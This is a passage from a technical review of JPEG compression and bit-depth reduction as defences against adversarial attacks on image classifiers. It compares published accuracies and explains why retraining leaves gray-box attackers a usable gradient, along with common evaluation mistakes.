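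The next table shows what JPEG compression at quality 75 does to several perturbations of a plain mid-grey block. Each perturbation changes red, green and blue equally, so it affects only the luminance channel.

| Perturbation of the block | Main coefficients | After rounding and decoding | L2 length afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel raised by 8 | 64 in the constant term | 64 | 100% |
| Spread evenly over all frequencies | 8 in each of the 64 | 43 erased, 21 kept | 69% |
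| Checkerboard of ±8 | 52.5 at the highest frequency | 50 | 78% |
| Checkerboard of ±4 | 26.3 at the highest frequency | 50 | 156% |
| Checkerboard of ±3 | 19.7 at the highest frequency | 0 | 0% |

The second and third perturbations have the same L2 length before compression. The second is spread evenly over all 64 frequencies, so each coefficient is only 8, and rounding erases it wherever the quantization step exceeds 16. That is true of 43 of the 64 steps, including nearly all the high frequencies. The other 21 are the low frequencies, where the steps are small. The third is a checkerboard, which puts most of its energy into a single coefficient of 52.5, at a high frequency that JPEG is supposed to remove. The step there is 50, so the coefficient is divided to 1.05, rounded to 1 and decoded as 50, which leaves it almost unchanged.

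The checkerboard of ±4 has a main coefficient of 26.3, just over half a step, so the encoder rounds it up to a whole step. The decoded pattern is the same as for ±8 and reaches 12 grey levels in the middle of the block, three times the amplitude the attacker added. At ±3, the coefficient rounds to zero and the pattern vanishes. JPEG removes patterns that are weak compared with their step size, and the steps are large at high frequencies.

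JPEG compression at quality 75 preserves a uniform change in brightness. Raising every pixel in a block by one grey level adds 8 to the block's constant term. That is exactly one quantization step, so the rounded value also rises by one step, whatever the block contains.

Most real blocks aren't flat, so the encoder rounds the sum of the image's coefficient and the perturbation's. Suppose the image has a coefficient of 22 at a frequency where the step is 50. Without the perturbation, it rounds to zero. A perturbation of 8 raises it to 30, which rounds to 50, so a change of 8 becomes a change of 50. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Distillation*, point out that such rounding errors can be larger than the original perturbation and weaken the defence.

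Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that models image coefficients at each frequency as a bell-shaped or more sharply peaked distribution centred on zero, with a width that varies between frequencies. If the coefficients were evenly spread, the arithmetic would be the same as for pixels. With a step of 50, a perturbation of 8 would make 16% of them jump by 50, so the average change would still be 8. But suppose that at some high frequency they follow a Laplace distribution (the sharply peaked kind) with a standard deviation of 5. The same perturbation then produces an average change of only about 0.2. High-frequency coefficients in smooth parts of a photograph are clustered far from any threshold, like the black pixels of a digit. Low-frequency coefficients range over many steps, as pixel values do in a photograph, so on average the perturbation survives rounding there.

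How well JPEG works therefore depends on which frequencies attacks perturb, and researchers describe this differently. Das and colleagues argue that attacks tend to add high frequencies, because they aren't designed to preserve the image's spectrum, and that quantisation removes them. Liu and colleagues plotted the coefficients of FGSM perturbations and found them spread almost at random over all 64 frequencies. These descriptions are largely compatible, because a photograph has little energy at high frequencies, so a perturbation spread evenly over all of them looks like high-frequency noise by comparison. But an even spread also leaves about a third of the coefficients at frequencies where the quantisation steps are small, and JPEG at quality 75 barely changes those.

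Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) reach a similar conclusion in *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks*. They say that quantisation weakens the high-frequency part of a perturbation but leaves the low-frequency part, and that compression harsh enough to remove the low-frequency part also makes the image itself hard for the network to classify.

### What the two transformations have in common

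Guo and colleagues suspect that bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression are weaker than defences that make random choices because both are deterministic. Repeating bit-depth reduction doesn't help, since a value already at one of the eight levels stays there.

Both also leave the picture recognisable, though 3-bit rounding moves pixel values by up to 1/14, or 18 grey levels, and breaks smooth skies into visible bands. For evenly spread values, the root-mean-square error is 0.041. On an image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5, that gives a normalised L2 dissimilarity of 0.08, larger than many perturbations that fool a network completely. Most clean photographs still keep their label because the rounding error doesn't point in a direction that raises the loss, whereas every part of the attacker's smaller perturbation does.

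Finally, neither transformation has a useful derivative. A rounded value is constant between thresholds and jumps at each one, so its derivative is zero between thresholds and undefined at them. In JPEG, the colour conversion and the cosine transform are matrix multiplications with well-defined derivatives, as *The Rate-Distortion-Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) explains, and chroma subsampling is averaging. The gradient is lost when JPEG rounds the coefficients, a step that *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) says "effectively annihilates backpropagation".

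The transformation's non-differentiability doesn't hinder the gray-box attacker, who never differentiates it. An attacker who does know about the transformation can differentiate a smooth approximation instead, and *Differentiable JPEG* (Reich, Debnath and colleagues, 2024) reviews several for JPEG.

### Stronger settings cost clean accuracy

Rounding to fewer levels leaves fewer pixels near a threshold, so a perturbation changes fewer of them. It changes each one by more, though, and the average change stays the same. If pixel values are evenly spread, a rise of 8/255 carries 22% of them over a threshold when there are eight levels and 3% when there are two. With two levels, each of those pixels jumps from black to white, and the picture loses most of its detail.

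Chen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ordinary networks without retraining them. Their attacker knew about the rounding and could change each value by at most 1/255 on ImageNet, using a single-step attack, and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, using a 40-step attack.

| Levels | Gap in grey levels | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (no reduction) | 1 | 94.5% | 27.5% | 95.0% | 4.2% |
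| 32 | 8 | 94.4% | 27.3% | 94.4% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 17 | 92.8% | 30.6% | 92.7% | 6.7% |
| 8 | 36 | 88.1% | 30.8% | 83.7% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 255 | 50.8% | 24.4% | 38.3% | 18.1% |

On ImageNet, reducing 256 levels to 8 raised accuracy under attack by 3.3 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 6.4 points. Both accuracies were lower with 2 levels than with 8. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack kept rising as the number of levels fell, but it stayed too low to be useful.

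With 8 levels on CIFAR-10, retraining on rounded images brought clean accuracy back up to 92.3% and raised accuracy under attack from 4.2% to 28.1%, but the attacker still fools the classifier on most images with changes of only 2/255.

JPEG's quality setting involves the same tradeoff. Liu and colleagues trained MobileNet, a small image classifier, on ImageNet pictures at quality 100 and tested it at lower qualities. At quality 50, it lost about 8% of its accuracy on clean images, and FGSM still succeeded 62% of the time. Prakash and colleagues found that accuracy on adversarial images rose and then fell as they compressed the images more heavily.

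Liu and colleagues attribute JPEG's weakness as a defense to its standard quantization table. The table discards high frequencies because people hardly notice them, but a network trained on sharp photographs may rely on them. Compression may therefore remove detail that the network needs, while the low-frequency part of the perturbation remains.

They also calculate how large the quantization steps must be to guarantee that a perturbation disappears. If each pixel changes by at most ε, no coefficient can change by more than 8ε, so a step larger than 16ε is enough. For ε = 8 grey levels, every step must exceed 128. At quality 75, the steps range from 5 to 61. With the standard table, the smallest step exceeds 128 only when the quality setting is 3 or lower out of 100.

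Even then, the guarantee holds only if the image's coefficients are already whole multiples of the quantization step. Otherwise, a small perturbation can still move one across a rounding threshold. Liu and colleagues propose ensuring this by compressing each image in the camera, before an attacker can alter it. This artificially creates the well-separated values that protect MNIST, but it doesn't help a service that accepts images from strangers.

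## Running the gray-box test before and after retraining

Guo and colleagues tested bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression in three set-ups, which differ in which network's weights the attacker uses and which network classifies the resulting image. In the table, h is the ordinary network, trained on unaltered photographs, and hᵣ is the retrained one.

| Set-up | The attacker uses | The defender classifies with | Output | Kind of test |
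|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | Ordinary network | Ordinary network | h(g(x′)) | Gray-box |
| Transfer | Ordinary network | Retrained network | hᵣ(g(x′)) | Black-box |
| After retraining | Retrained network | Retrained network | hᵣ(g(x′)) | Gray-box |

In all three, the defender applies the transformation g before classification and the attacker ignores it.

The transfer test is a black-box test because the attacker doesn't have the weights of the network being tested. Accuracy can rise in this test for several reasons at once. The transformation may remove part of the perturbation, and the retrained network may be better at recognising blocky or banded pictures, attacked or not. The perturbation may also have little effect on the retrained network because the attacker built it for the ordinary network's weights. This last effect doesn't depend on the transformation, and it disappears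 once the attacker has the retrained weights. One could measure it by training a second ordinary network from a different random start and giving it the same adversarial images, untransformed. Guo and colleagues don't report such a control.

In the test after retraining, the attacker computes gradients for the retrained network hᵣ, the same network that will classify the perturbed image, so any protection has to come from the transformation. A gray-box attacker would attack a retrained defence in this way.

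The before-retraining test applies to a defender who runs a downloaded network unchanged. If the defender has retrained the network, the transfer test applies while the new weights stay secret, and the after-retraining test applies once they leak.

### What happened to the two transformations

Guo and colleagues ran all three tests on ImageNet with ResNet-50 and the four attacks described earlier, fixing bit-depth reduction at 3 bits and JPEG compression at quality 75. For retraining, they randomly cropped and resized the training photographs, as usual, and transformed each crop before it entered the network. They plotted accuracy against normalised L2 dissimilarity, up to about 0.08, for increasingly strong versions of each attack.

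With no transformation, the attacks fooled ResNet-50 on nearly every image, except for FGSM, which succeeded on 80% to 90%.

Before retraining, the transformations undid some of this damage. Cropping did best, and Guo and colleagues suspected that this was partly due to training, since the ordinary network had seen randomly cropped photographs but none altered by the other transformations. A network that has trouble with 3-bit images will misclassify some of them even if rounding has removed the whole perturbation.

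In the transfer test, retraining the network "dramatically improves the effectiveness" of every transformation, including bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression. But when the attacks use the retrained networks' own weights, bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression are "weak defenses", and the other three transformations work better.

Guo and colleagues plotted accuracy curves for bit-depth reduction and JPEG but didn't publish exact figures for either in any of the three tests. Their tables cover only the other transformations. For comparison, accuracy with image quilting fell from about 65% in the transfer test to between 31% and 40% after retraining, at a dissimilarity of 0.06, and they still considered it fairly robust.

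The documentation that Guo and colleagues released with their code gives no accuracies, and they provide retrained networks, with preset attack strengths, only for total variation minimisation and quilting. Anyone who wants the missing numbers has to retrain the networks for bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression and find suitable attack strengths. They should also check the bit-depth option, because its default of 8 leaves an ordinary 8-bit image unchanged.

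### SHIELD and the 98% figure

The following year, Das and colleagues reported that JPEG-based defences eliminate up to 98% of gray-box attacks, which sounds like the opposite result. Their defence, SHIELD, compresses each block of an image at a JPEG quality chosen at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80. Four networks then vote on the label, each having been retrained at one of those qualities, a step Das and colleagues call "vaccination". SHIELD is also fast, compressing all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in 150 seconds.

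The table gives a selection of their accuracies. Das and colleagues made all the adversarial images with the ordinary network, a variant of ResNet-50.

| Defence | No attack | CW-L2 | DeepFool | I-FGSM, ε = 4 | FGSM, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissimilarity | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0020 | 0.0533 | 0.0597 |
| None | 75.6% | 10.3% | 9.8% | 7.5% | 18.4% |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 75.0% | 74.4% | 74.4% | 52.5% | 44.0% |
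| JPEG, quality 80 | 74.2% | 73.9% | 73.9% | 57.9% | 46.7% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 73.0% | 72.5% | 72.5% | 60.7% | 49.3% |
| JPEG, quality 40 | 71.5% | 71.0% | 71.1% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.7% | 67.3% | 67.3% | 62.4% | 55.8% |
| SHIELD | 72.1% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 65.6% | 59.3% |

The 98% matches the share of lost accuracy that JPEG restored against DeepFool. The attack lowered the network's accuracy by 65.8 percentage points, from 75.6% to 9.8%, and compression at quality 100 restored 64.6 of them. At the same quality, JPEG restored 66% of the lost accuracy against I-FGSM and 45% against FGSM. At quality 80, close to the 75 that Guo and colleagues used, it restored 74% and 49%.

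So the 98% figure is correct for two attacks whose perturbations are more than twenty times smaller than those of the other two. Das and colleagues chose not to enlarge the DeepFool and CW-L2 perturbations, whereas Guo and colleagues enlarged them before testing the defence. For attacks on the ordinary network, Guo and colleagues' code multiplies the CW-L2 perturbation by 31.5, which gives a dissimilarity of about 0.06, according to a comment in the code. The dissimilarity must have been about 0.002 before the multiplication, close to the value in SHIELD's table.

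The other difference is which network they attacked. The JPEG rows of the table are a before-retraining test, in which the attacker made the images with the ordinary network and the same network classified them. The SHIELD row is a transfer test, because four retrained networks vote on images that the attacker made with the original. Guo and colleagues found the two transformations weak in an after-retraining test, which Das and colleagues didn't run, so SHIELD's results don't contradict that finding.

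Even when the attacker used the wrong weights, SHIELD's accuracy fell steadily as FGSM got stronger, from 72.1% on clean images to 66.3% at ε = 2, 59.3% at ε = 4 and 48.6% at ε = 8. Increasing the votes from four to 64, with eight retrained networks each voting at eight qualities, only raised accuracy at ε = 8 to 49.8%. Cornelius, Das and colleagues later tested SHIELD against better-informed attackers.

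### How the result changes with the size of the perturbation

The dependence on perturbation size was already known when both groups began. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) attacked OverFeat, an older ImageNet network, with FGSM at three strengths and compressed the attacked images at quality 75. They found that JPEG often reversed small perturbations but did little against larger ones. Zhang and Gao later ran the same kind of test on a variant of ResNet-50, also at quality 75, in *Countering Adversarial Examples*.

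The next table combines their FGSM results with Das and colleagues' result at JPEG quality 80. All the results are from tests before retraining. The last column gives the share of lost accuracy that JPEG restored.

| ε, in grey levels | Network | JPEG quality | No attack | Attacked | Attacked, then JPEG | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OverFeat | 75 | 58% | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 2 | ResNet-50 | 75 | 65.4% | 17.5% | 41.1% | 49% |
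| 4 | ResNet-50 | 75 | 65.4% | 14.4% | 29.4% | 29% |
| 4 | ResNet-50 | 80 | 75.6% | 18.4% | 46.7% | 49% |
| 5 | OverFeat | 75 | 58% | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 8 | ResNet-50 | 75 | 65.4% | 13.2% | 21.1% | 15% |
| 10 | OverFeat | 75 | 58% | 9% | 17% | 16% |

The two rows for ε = 4 differ by more than a small difference in compression quality can explain. The two ResNet-50s also differ by ten points in accuracy on clean images, so the groups probably prepared their images or networks differently. In both studies, though, JPEG restores a large part of the lost accuracy when each pixel value changes by one or two grey levels, and about a sixth when it changes by eight or ten. According to Dziugaite and colleagues, even their largest perturbations are barely visible to an untrained eye.

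Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether JPEG helps only by adding noise that disrupts a delicate pattern. They took the changes that compression had made to each adversarial image, shuffled them randomly among the pixels, and added them to the adversarial image instead of compressing it. At ε = 1, accuracy was 7% with the shuffled changes, 48% with real compression and 23% with no treatment. The size of JPEG's changes therefore can't explain the recovery. Their location matters, as one would expect if quantisation cancels parts of the perturbation.

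The type of attack matters as well as its size. In SHIELD's table, I-FGSM does more damage than FGSM to the undefended network (7.5% accuracy against 18.4%) but less after JPEG compression at quality 80 (57.9% against 46.7%). Zhang and Gao found the same at ε = 4, where accuracy after JPEG was 50.0% for I-FGSM and 29.4% for FGSM. Small differences in perturbation length may contribute, but a plausible explanation is that I-FGSM's ten or so steps fit the perturbation more closely to the untransformed image than FGSM's single step does, so compression disrupts it more. Testing only the attack that is strongest against the undefended network would therefore overstate how well JPEG works.

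Dissimilarity depends on how the pixel values are scaled, so perturbation sizes from different papers must be compared with care. On a scale from 0 to 1, FGSM with ε at four grey levels has a dissimilarity of about 0.03 for an image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5. Das and colleagues give 0.0597, which makes sense if they measured the images after rescaling them to run from −1 to 1, a common input format for this type of network. The code from Guo and colleagues also measures dissimilarity on rescaled values, after subtracting each channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which also roughly doubles the ratio. The figures in the two papers are therefore probably comparable, but 0.06 in either may mean a change of about four grey levels per pixel, rather than the eight it would mean on the 0 to 1 scale.

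### A comparison in which JPEG did well

JPEG looks better in some comparisons because of the methods researchers compared it with. In *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*, Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018) tested it against five other ways of smoothing an image. One was a low-pass filter, which suppresses high frequencies. Two used principal component analysis, which keeps only the patterns that account for most of the variation in an image. The other two used wavelets, which are short localised waves. One of these kept only a coarse version of the image, and the other, soft-thresholding, shrank every wavelet coefficient towards zero.

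They made adversarial images for Inception-v3 with FGSM, I-FGSM and CW-L2, smoothed them, and fed them back to the same network without retraining it. Like Guo and colleagues, they enlarged the CW-L2 perturbations. JPEG mostly matched or beat the other methods at all perturbation sizes, except against FGSM with large perturbations, where soft-thresholding and one of the principal-component methods did better.

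This test was run before retraining, so it doesn't bear on the finding that JPEG is weak after retraining. It also doesn't include bit-depth reduction, cropping, total variation minimisation or quilting. It does show that JPEG works well compared with other smoothing filters, which seems compatible with Guo and colleagues' results.

Shaham and colleagues also compressed much harder, at quality 23. In libjpeg, the quantisation steps at that quality are more than four times as large as at quality 75. Accuracy on clean images fell from 95.6% to 88.3%, whereas soft-thresholding left it at 91.1%. (The starting accuracy is so high because they used 1,000 images from a 2017 competition, nearly all of which Inception-v3 classifies correctly.)

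### A 2026 test with numbers

A more recent paper, *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives figures for the after-retraining test. The researchers mainly studied their own filter, which simulates the electrical connections between light-sensitive cells in the eye. For comparison, they used bit-depth reduction to 3 bits and JPEG compression at quality 75, following Guo and colleagues' settings.

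They converted CIFAR-10 images to grayscale, transformed them, and trained ResNet-50, VGG19 and Inception-v3 on the results. They then computed adversarial images directly from the trained networks, transformed those images, and classified them with the same networks. This is the after-retraining test, because the attacker had the retrained weights but did not account for the transformation.

The networks classify about 89% of clean images correctly. FGSM with ε = 0.015 (about four grey levels) reduced accuracy with either transformation to about 20%. PGD, taking 30 steps within a limit of 0.03 (about eight grey levels), reduced it to about 10%, the accuracy expected from random guessing among ten equally common classes. Yue and colleagues also tried setting random pixels to black or white during training, but this made little difference to networks with either transformation and sometimes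 made them less robust.

Their own filter kept between 44% and 68% accuracy under the same PGD attack, so a pre-processing defence can pass this test. But the attack succeeded when Yue and colleagues let the attacker compute gradients through the filter, so passing doesn't guarantee that a defence is secure.

These numbers come from 32-by-32 grey images and can't replace the missing ImageNet values. The conversion to grey also puts JPEG at a disadvantage, because it leaves no colour noise for JPEG to remove. Still, the results agree with those of Guo and colleagues on a different dataset and with two architectures besides ResNet-50, and the accuracies strongly support the word "weak".

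### Mistakes that make a weak defence look strong

Testing only against minimal perturbations makes almost any transformation look good. Besides JPEG, Das and colleagues tried median filters, which replace each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and a version of total variation smoothing. For every method and setting, accuracy under CW-L2 and DeepFool was within 0.7 points of accuracy on clean images. One median filter blurred the images enough to cut clean accuracy to 58.5%, yet accuracy under the two attacks was 58.2% and 58.1%. JPEG at quality 100 did equally well, although in libjpeg that setting makes every quantisation step as small as the format allows. Results this uniform are no help in choosing a method. The remedy is to enlarge the perturbation in stages and report accuracy at each size.

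Making the adversarial images with a different network can raise the classifier's accuracy more than the defence does. In Zhang and Gao's tests, I-FGSM at ε = 4 cut the accuracy of an undefended 50-layer ResNet to 9.5% when the attack used that network's own weights, but only to 54.7% when it used a 101-layer ResNet. JPEG compression raised accuracy only to 50.0% against the direct attack. Much of the gain in a transfer test could therefore come from the change of network rather than the transformation. The effect may be smaller when the defender retrains the same architecture, because the 101-layer network has a different one.

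Shaham and colleagues saw something similar when they made adversarial images with Inception-v3 and classified them with Inception-v4. With no defence, perturbations with a dissimilarity below 0.08 generally caused only a modest drop in accuracy. Most papers use perturbations of this size, so a defence could recover little accuracy.

Zhang and Gao nevertheless made the same mistake with their own defence, which combines a modified form of JPEG with several fine-tuned networks. In their gray-box test, they attacked only the original network. Their defence scored higher against I-FGSM at ε = 2 (68.0%) than with no attack (66.5%), which suggests that the attack wasn't aimed at the defended classifier.

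*A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025) reports that, on the same set of FGSM images, an ordinary ResNet-18 had 62.7% accuracy and a network retrained on compressed images had 81.6%. The paper takes the difference as a sign that compression suppresses the attack. But FGSM uses the gradient of a single network, so the images were made to fool at most one of the two, presumably the ordinary one. In *Keep It Real* (2025), accuracy with JPEG compression was 70.3% with no attack, 65.7% under a black-box PGD attack, and 8.7% under a white-box one. The white-box attacker also knows about the compression, so access to the weights accounts for only part of the gap between the two attacks.

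The tester can easily check for this mistake by running the adversarial images, before they are transformed, through the same network that will classify them afterward. If the test is done after retraining and uses a strong iterative attack, accuracy should be close to zero. If it is already high, the attack is faulty or aimed at another network, and high accuracy on the transformed images is not evidence that the transformation works.

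Papers also count clean errors differently, and this alone can move a result by more than 20 points. Take JPEG at quality 20 against FGSM in SHIELD's table:

| What the tester reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 55.8 | 56% |
| Share of lost accuracy restored | (55.8 − 18.4) / (75.6 − 18.4) | 65% |
| Share of the undefended network's clean accuracy | 55.8 / 75.6 | 74% |
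| Share of the defended network's clean accuracy | 55.8 / 67.7 | 82% |

The 82% figure makes compression look best because it leaves out the eight points of accuracy that compression loses on clean images. Guo and colleagues write that quilting defends against 80% to 90% of attacks in the transfer test, where its accuracy was about 65%. They seem to have divided that accuracy by the 76% that the ordinary network scores on clean images. Their paper and code also define an attack's success rate differently. The paper's formula counts every image whose label changes, while the code leaves out images that the network got wrong to begin with. Readers can work out any of the other figures if they are given accuracy under attack and clean accuracy with and without the transformation.

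Choosing the defense's setting after seeing the attack is a subtler mistake. Shaham and colleagues chose the parameters that made each method do best in the gray-box test. That makes the comparison between methods fair, but it probably overstates how well each would do against a new attack. In SHIELD's table, the best JPEG quality is 100 or 90 against the two minimal attacks, 30 against I-FGSM (which scored 62.5%) and 20 against FGSM. A defender has to choose one quality before the images arrive. At quality 100, which gave the 98% figure, the network's accuracy under FGSM is 44%.

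## Why retraining leaves the attacker a usable gradient

Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression both round numbers, and rounding has no useful derivative. One might expect that to frustrate an attacker who relies on gradients. Yet ordinary gradient attacks got past both transformations once the attacker had the retrained network's weights. The likely explanation has five steps:

1. The transformation changes the training images but isn't a layer of the network, so the retrained network is as differentiable as before.
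2. The gray-box attacker differentiates only the network, so the transformation's missing derivative never comes up.
3. The attack works if enough of the perturbation survives the transformation.
4. Retraining teaches the network to give the same label with and without the transformation. Where this also holds for an adversarial image, the wrong label carries over.
5. A retrained network has to rely on features that survive the transformation, so its gradient should favour perturbations that survive too.

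Steps 1 and 2 follow from how the defender trains the network and how the attacker computes gradients. The other steps depend on what networks learn, and the evidence on that is patchier.

### The transformation stays out of the gradient

Let L(z) be the retrained network's loss on an image z, with the true label fixed. Let w be the network's weights and J(x) the matrix of derivatives of the transformation g at the image x.

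| Who computes a gradient | Formula | Contains the derivative of g? |
|---|---|---|
| Defender, during training | derivative of L(g(x)) with respect to w | No |
| Gray-box attacker | ∇L(x) | No |
| White-box attacker | J(x)ᵀ · ∇L(g(x)) | Yes |

Retraining treats each transformed photograph as fixed input and differentiates the loss with respect to the weights alone. A defender could transform all the photographs in advance, save them and delete the transformation software, and training would still work. The retrained network has the same layers as an ordinary ResNet-50 but different weights.

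Only the white-box attacker has to differentiate through the preprocessing step, whose Jacobian is J(x). For bit-depth reduction, J(x) is zero at nearly every image, so the chain rule gives a gradient of zero and the white-box attacker needs a workaround. The gray-box attacker computes ∇L(x), the exact gradient of the retrained network.

Even if a gradient exists, it may be useless, because the attacker evaluates it at the untransformed image x, while the system classifies g(x). A network trained on 3-bit images has received only eight values per colour channel, and an ordinary photograph contains many values in between. If the network behaved erratically between the eight levels, its gradient there would be little help in fooling it on rounded images.

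JPEG compression is a less drastic change. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that most image classifiers learn from photographs that are already JPEG-compressed. Retraining on compressed copies therefore gives the network twice-compressed photographs, which differ little from the originals.

### When the wrong label carries over

Suppose the retrained network misclassifies the attacker's adversarial image x′. The system classifies g(x′), not x′, so the attack fails if the transformation g removes enough of the perturbation.

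How much of a perturbation these transformations remove depends on the kind of perturbation. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) tested this with the boundary attack, which starts from a heavily altered image that the classifier gets wrong and moves it towards the original, using only the labels the classifier returns. With ordinary random noise as its search steps, the attack made no progress against JPEG at quality 75 or bit-depth reduction to 3 bits. With smooth, low-frequency noise it succeeded against both, and after 30,000 queries the mean squared perturbation was about 0.001, which is a typical change of eight grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attacker didn't need to know which transformation the system used but, unlike the attacker in Guo and colleagues' test, did get feedback from the defended system.

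Two other papers support this. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) found that the leading ImageNet defences of the time were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended networks. *MetaCloak-JPEG* adds perturbations to photographs to stop people making deepfakes from them. Optimising these perturbations to survive JPEG compression moved their energy into low and middle frequencies.

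The attack also succeeds if the network gives x′ and g(x′) the same label, whatever happens to the perturbation. Accuracy on transformed adversarial images therefore can't exceed accuracy on the untransformed ones plus the share of images whose label the transformation changes. If the attack leaves 5% accuracy and the transformation changes the label of 10% of the adversarial images, the defended system classifies at most 15% correctly.

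Retraining should make label changes rarer, at least on clean images. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) show how large the effect can be. They removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10 photographs, keeping only the lowest 16 by 16 of the 32-by-32 frequency coefficients. An ordinary network classified only 27% of these smoothed images correctly. A network trained on smoothed images classified about 90% of them correctly, and lost only about three points on the original photographs, although it was never trained on them.

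### Does the gradient favour perturbations that survive?

A two-pixel image shows why retraining might change the attack. Suppose the transformation replaces both pixels with their average. An ordinary classifier computes the score 3x₁ − x₂ − 0.8 and labels the image "cat" when the score is positive. The image (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.2. FGSM with ε = 0.1 turns it into (0.4, 0.6), which scores −0.2, so the classifier labels it "dog". Averaging removes the whole perturbation, which returns the image to (0.5, 0.5) and the label to "cat".

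The defender now retrains on averaged images, in which the two pixels are always equal, and gets the score x₁ + x₂ − 0.9. The original image scores 0.1. FGSM lowers both pixels and gives (0.4, 0.4), which scores −0.1. Averaging doesn't change this image, so the classifier still labels it "dog".

The retrained classifier's weights are equal because it was trained on averaged images. In a linear classifier, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a multiple of the input image, so each training step adds a multiple of an averaged image to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they stay equal. The gradient with respect to the pixels is a multiple of the weights, so averaging can't remove any of it. The same reasoning applies to any linear classifier and any filter that deletes some frequencies and leaves the rest unchanged. It doesn't apply to rounding, because rounded images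 can still differ from one another in every direction, or to deep networks, because they aren't linear.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues came closest to testing this directly in deep networks. They restricted DeepFool to a chosen band of frequencies and measured how large the perturbation had to be to change the label. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this size was similar in every band. For a network trained on images smoothed with a filter, it was very large in the bands that the filter had removed. Continuing to train the ordinary network on smoothed images for a few passes through the training data had the same effect. The smallest perturbations that fooled the retrained network therefore used frequencies that the filter keeps.

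They also checked that the data, not the architecture, determined which frequencies were vulnerable. When they swapped the high and low frequencies in every training image, the vulnerable band moved with them on MNIST and ImageNet. The effect was less obvious on CIFAR-10 because the ordinary network was already about equally vulnerable at all frequencies.

Other changes to the training images also move the attack to different frequencies. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) ran PGD on two CIFAR-10 networks. The perturbations for the ordinary network were spread evenly over all frequencies, while those for the adversarially trained network were concentrated in the low frequencies, as natural photographs are. Training on images with added random noise made networks much less sensitive to high-frequency changes and slightly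 more sensitive to changes at the very lowest frequencies. Yin and colleagues argue that JPEG "should not be expected to be robust to worst-case perturbations", because even an ordinary network is vulnerable at nearly every frequency, including those that JPEG keeps.

Frequency alone doesn't predict how retraining affects a network. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, its accuracy on the foggiest images fell from 74% to 46%. The transformation used in training also affects which frequencies a network relies on. According to *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks* (2022), training on rescaled images biases a network towards low frequencies, while training on rotated images biases it towards high ones.

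JPEG partly resembles the smoothing filter because it erases weak high-frequency patterns, but it keeps strong ones, such as those at sharp edges. A network retrained on JPEG images can therefore still use some high frequencies, so an attack on it may put part of its perturbation into patterns that compression removes.

The frequency studies are of little help with bit depth, because rounding treats every pixel alike. *TREND* (2020) provides some indirect evidence by testing whether adversarial images made on CIFAR-10 networks trained at different input bit depths also fool other networks. Images made on networks with one or two bits per channel rarely transferred, while those made on networks with more than two bits transferred better. A 3-bit network's gradient therefore seems useful for attacking other networks, though an image that fools another network may not survive the rounding used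 by the network it was made on.

The claim that retraining steers attacks towards perturbations that survive the transformation is therefore well supported for smoothing filters, but it is still a hypothesis for JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction. One could easily test it by attacking an ordinary and a retrained network with the same method and comparing how much of each perturbation the transformation removes.

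### Why non-differentiability can't explain the ranking

Guo and colleagues attribute the success of total variation minimisation and image quilting to "their non-differentiable nature and their inherent randomness". They reason that a good transformation is one the attacker can't build into the attack. Median filtering, for example, is probably a weak defence in their view, because an attacker can backpropagate through it.

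This is a good reason to expect trouble for a white-box attacker. It can't explain the results of the gray-box test, in which the attacker didn't try to build in any transformation. The ranking doesn't follow differentiability either:

| Transformation | Useful derivative | Random | After-retraining test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction | No | No | Weak |
| JPEG compression | No | No | Weak |
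| Cropping and rescaling | Yes | Yes | Fairly robust |
| Total variation minimisation | Hard to obtain | Yes | Fairly robust |
| Image quilting | No | Yes | Fairly robust |

Once the software has chosen a crop, cropping and rescaling only copies pixels and takes weighted averages of them, which any deep-learning library can differentiate. It still worked better as a defense than bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, which have no useful derivative.

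Randomness does match the ranking, and Guo and colleagues think it particularly important. But an attacker who is unaware of the transformation cannot prepare for it, whether it is random or fixed. Suppose the defender drew one random set of pixels for total variation minimisation and used it for every image. The gray-box attack would be the same, and so would its average success. Randomness can help in this test if the system combines several draws, as cropping does by averaging predictions over 30 crops. Otherwise, the differences must come from how thoroughly each transformation disrupts the perturbation and how the network responds to what is left.

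### A one-dimensional model of the trade-off

Retraining has a cost that one can calculate exactly in a simple case. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, study defences that transform the image at random. They write such a defence as t_θ, where θ stands for the random draw, and call a classifier F invariant to it if

F(t_θ(x)) = F(x) for every draw θ and every image x.

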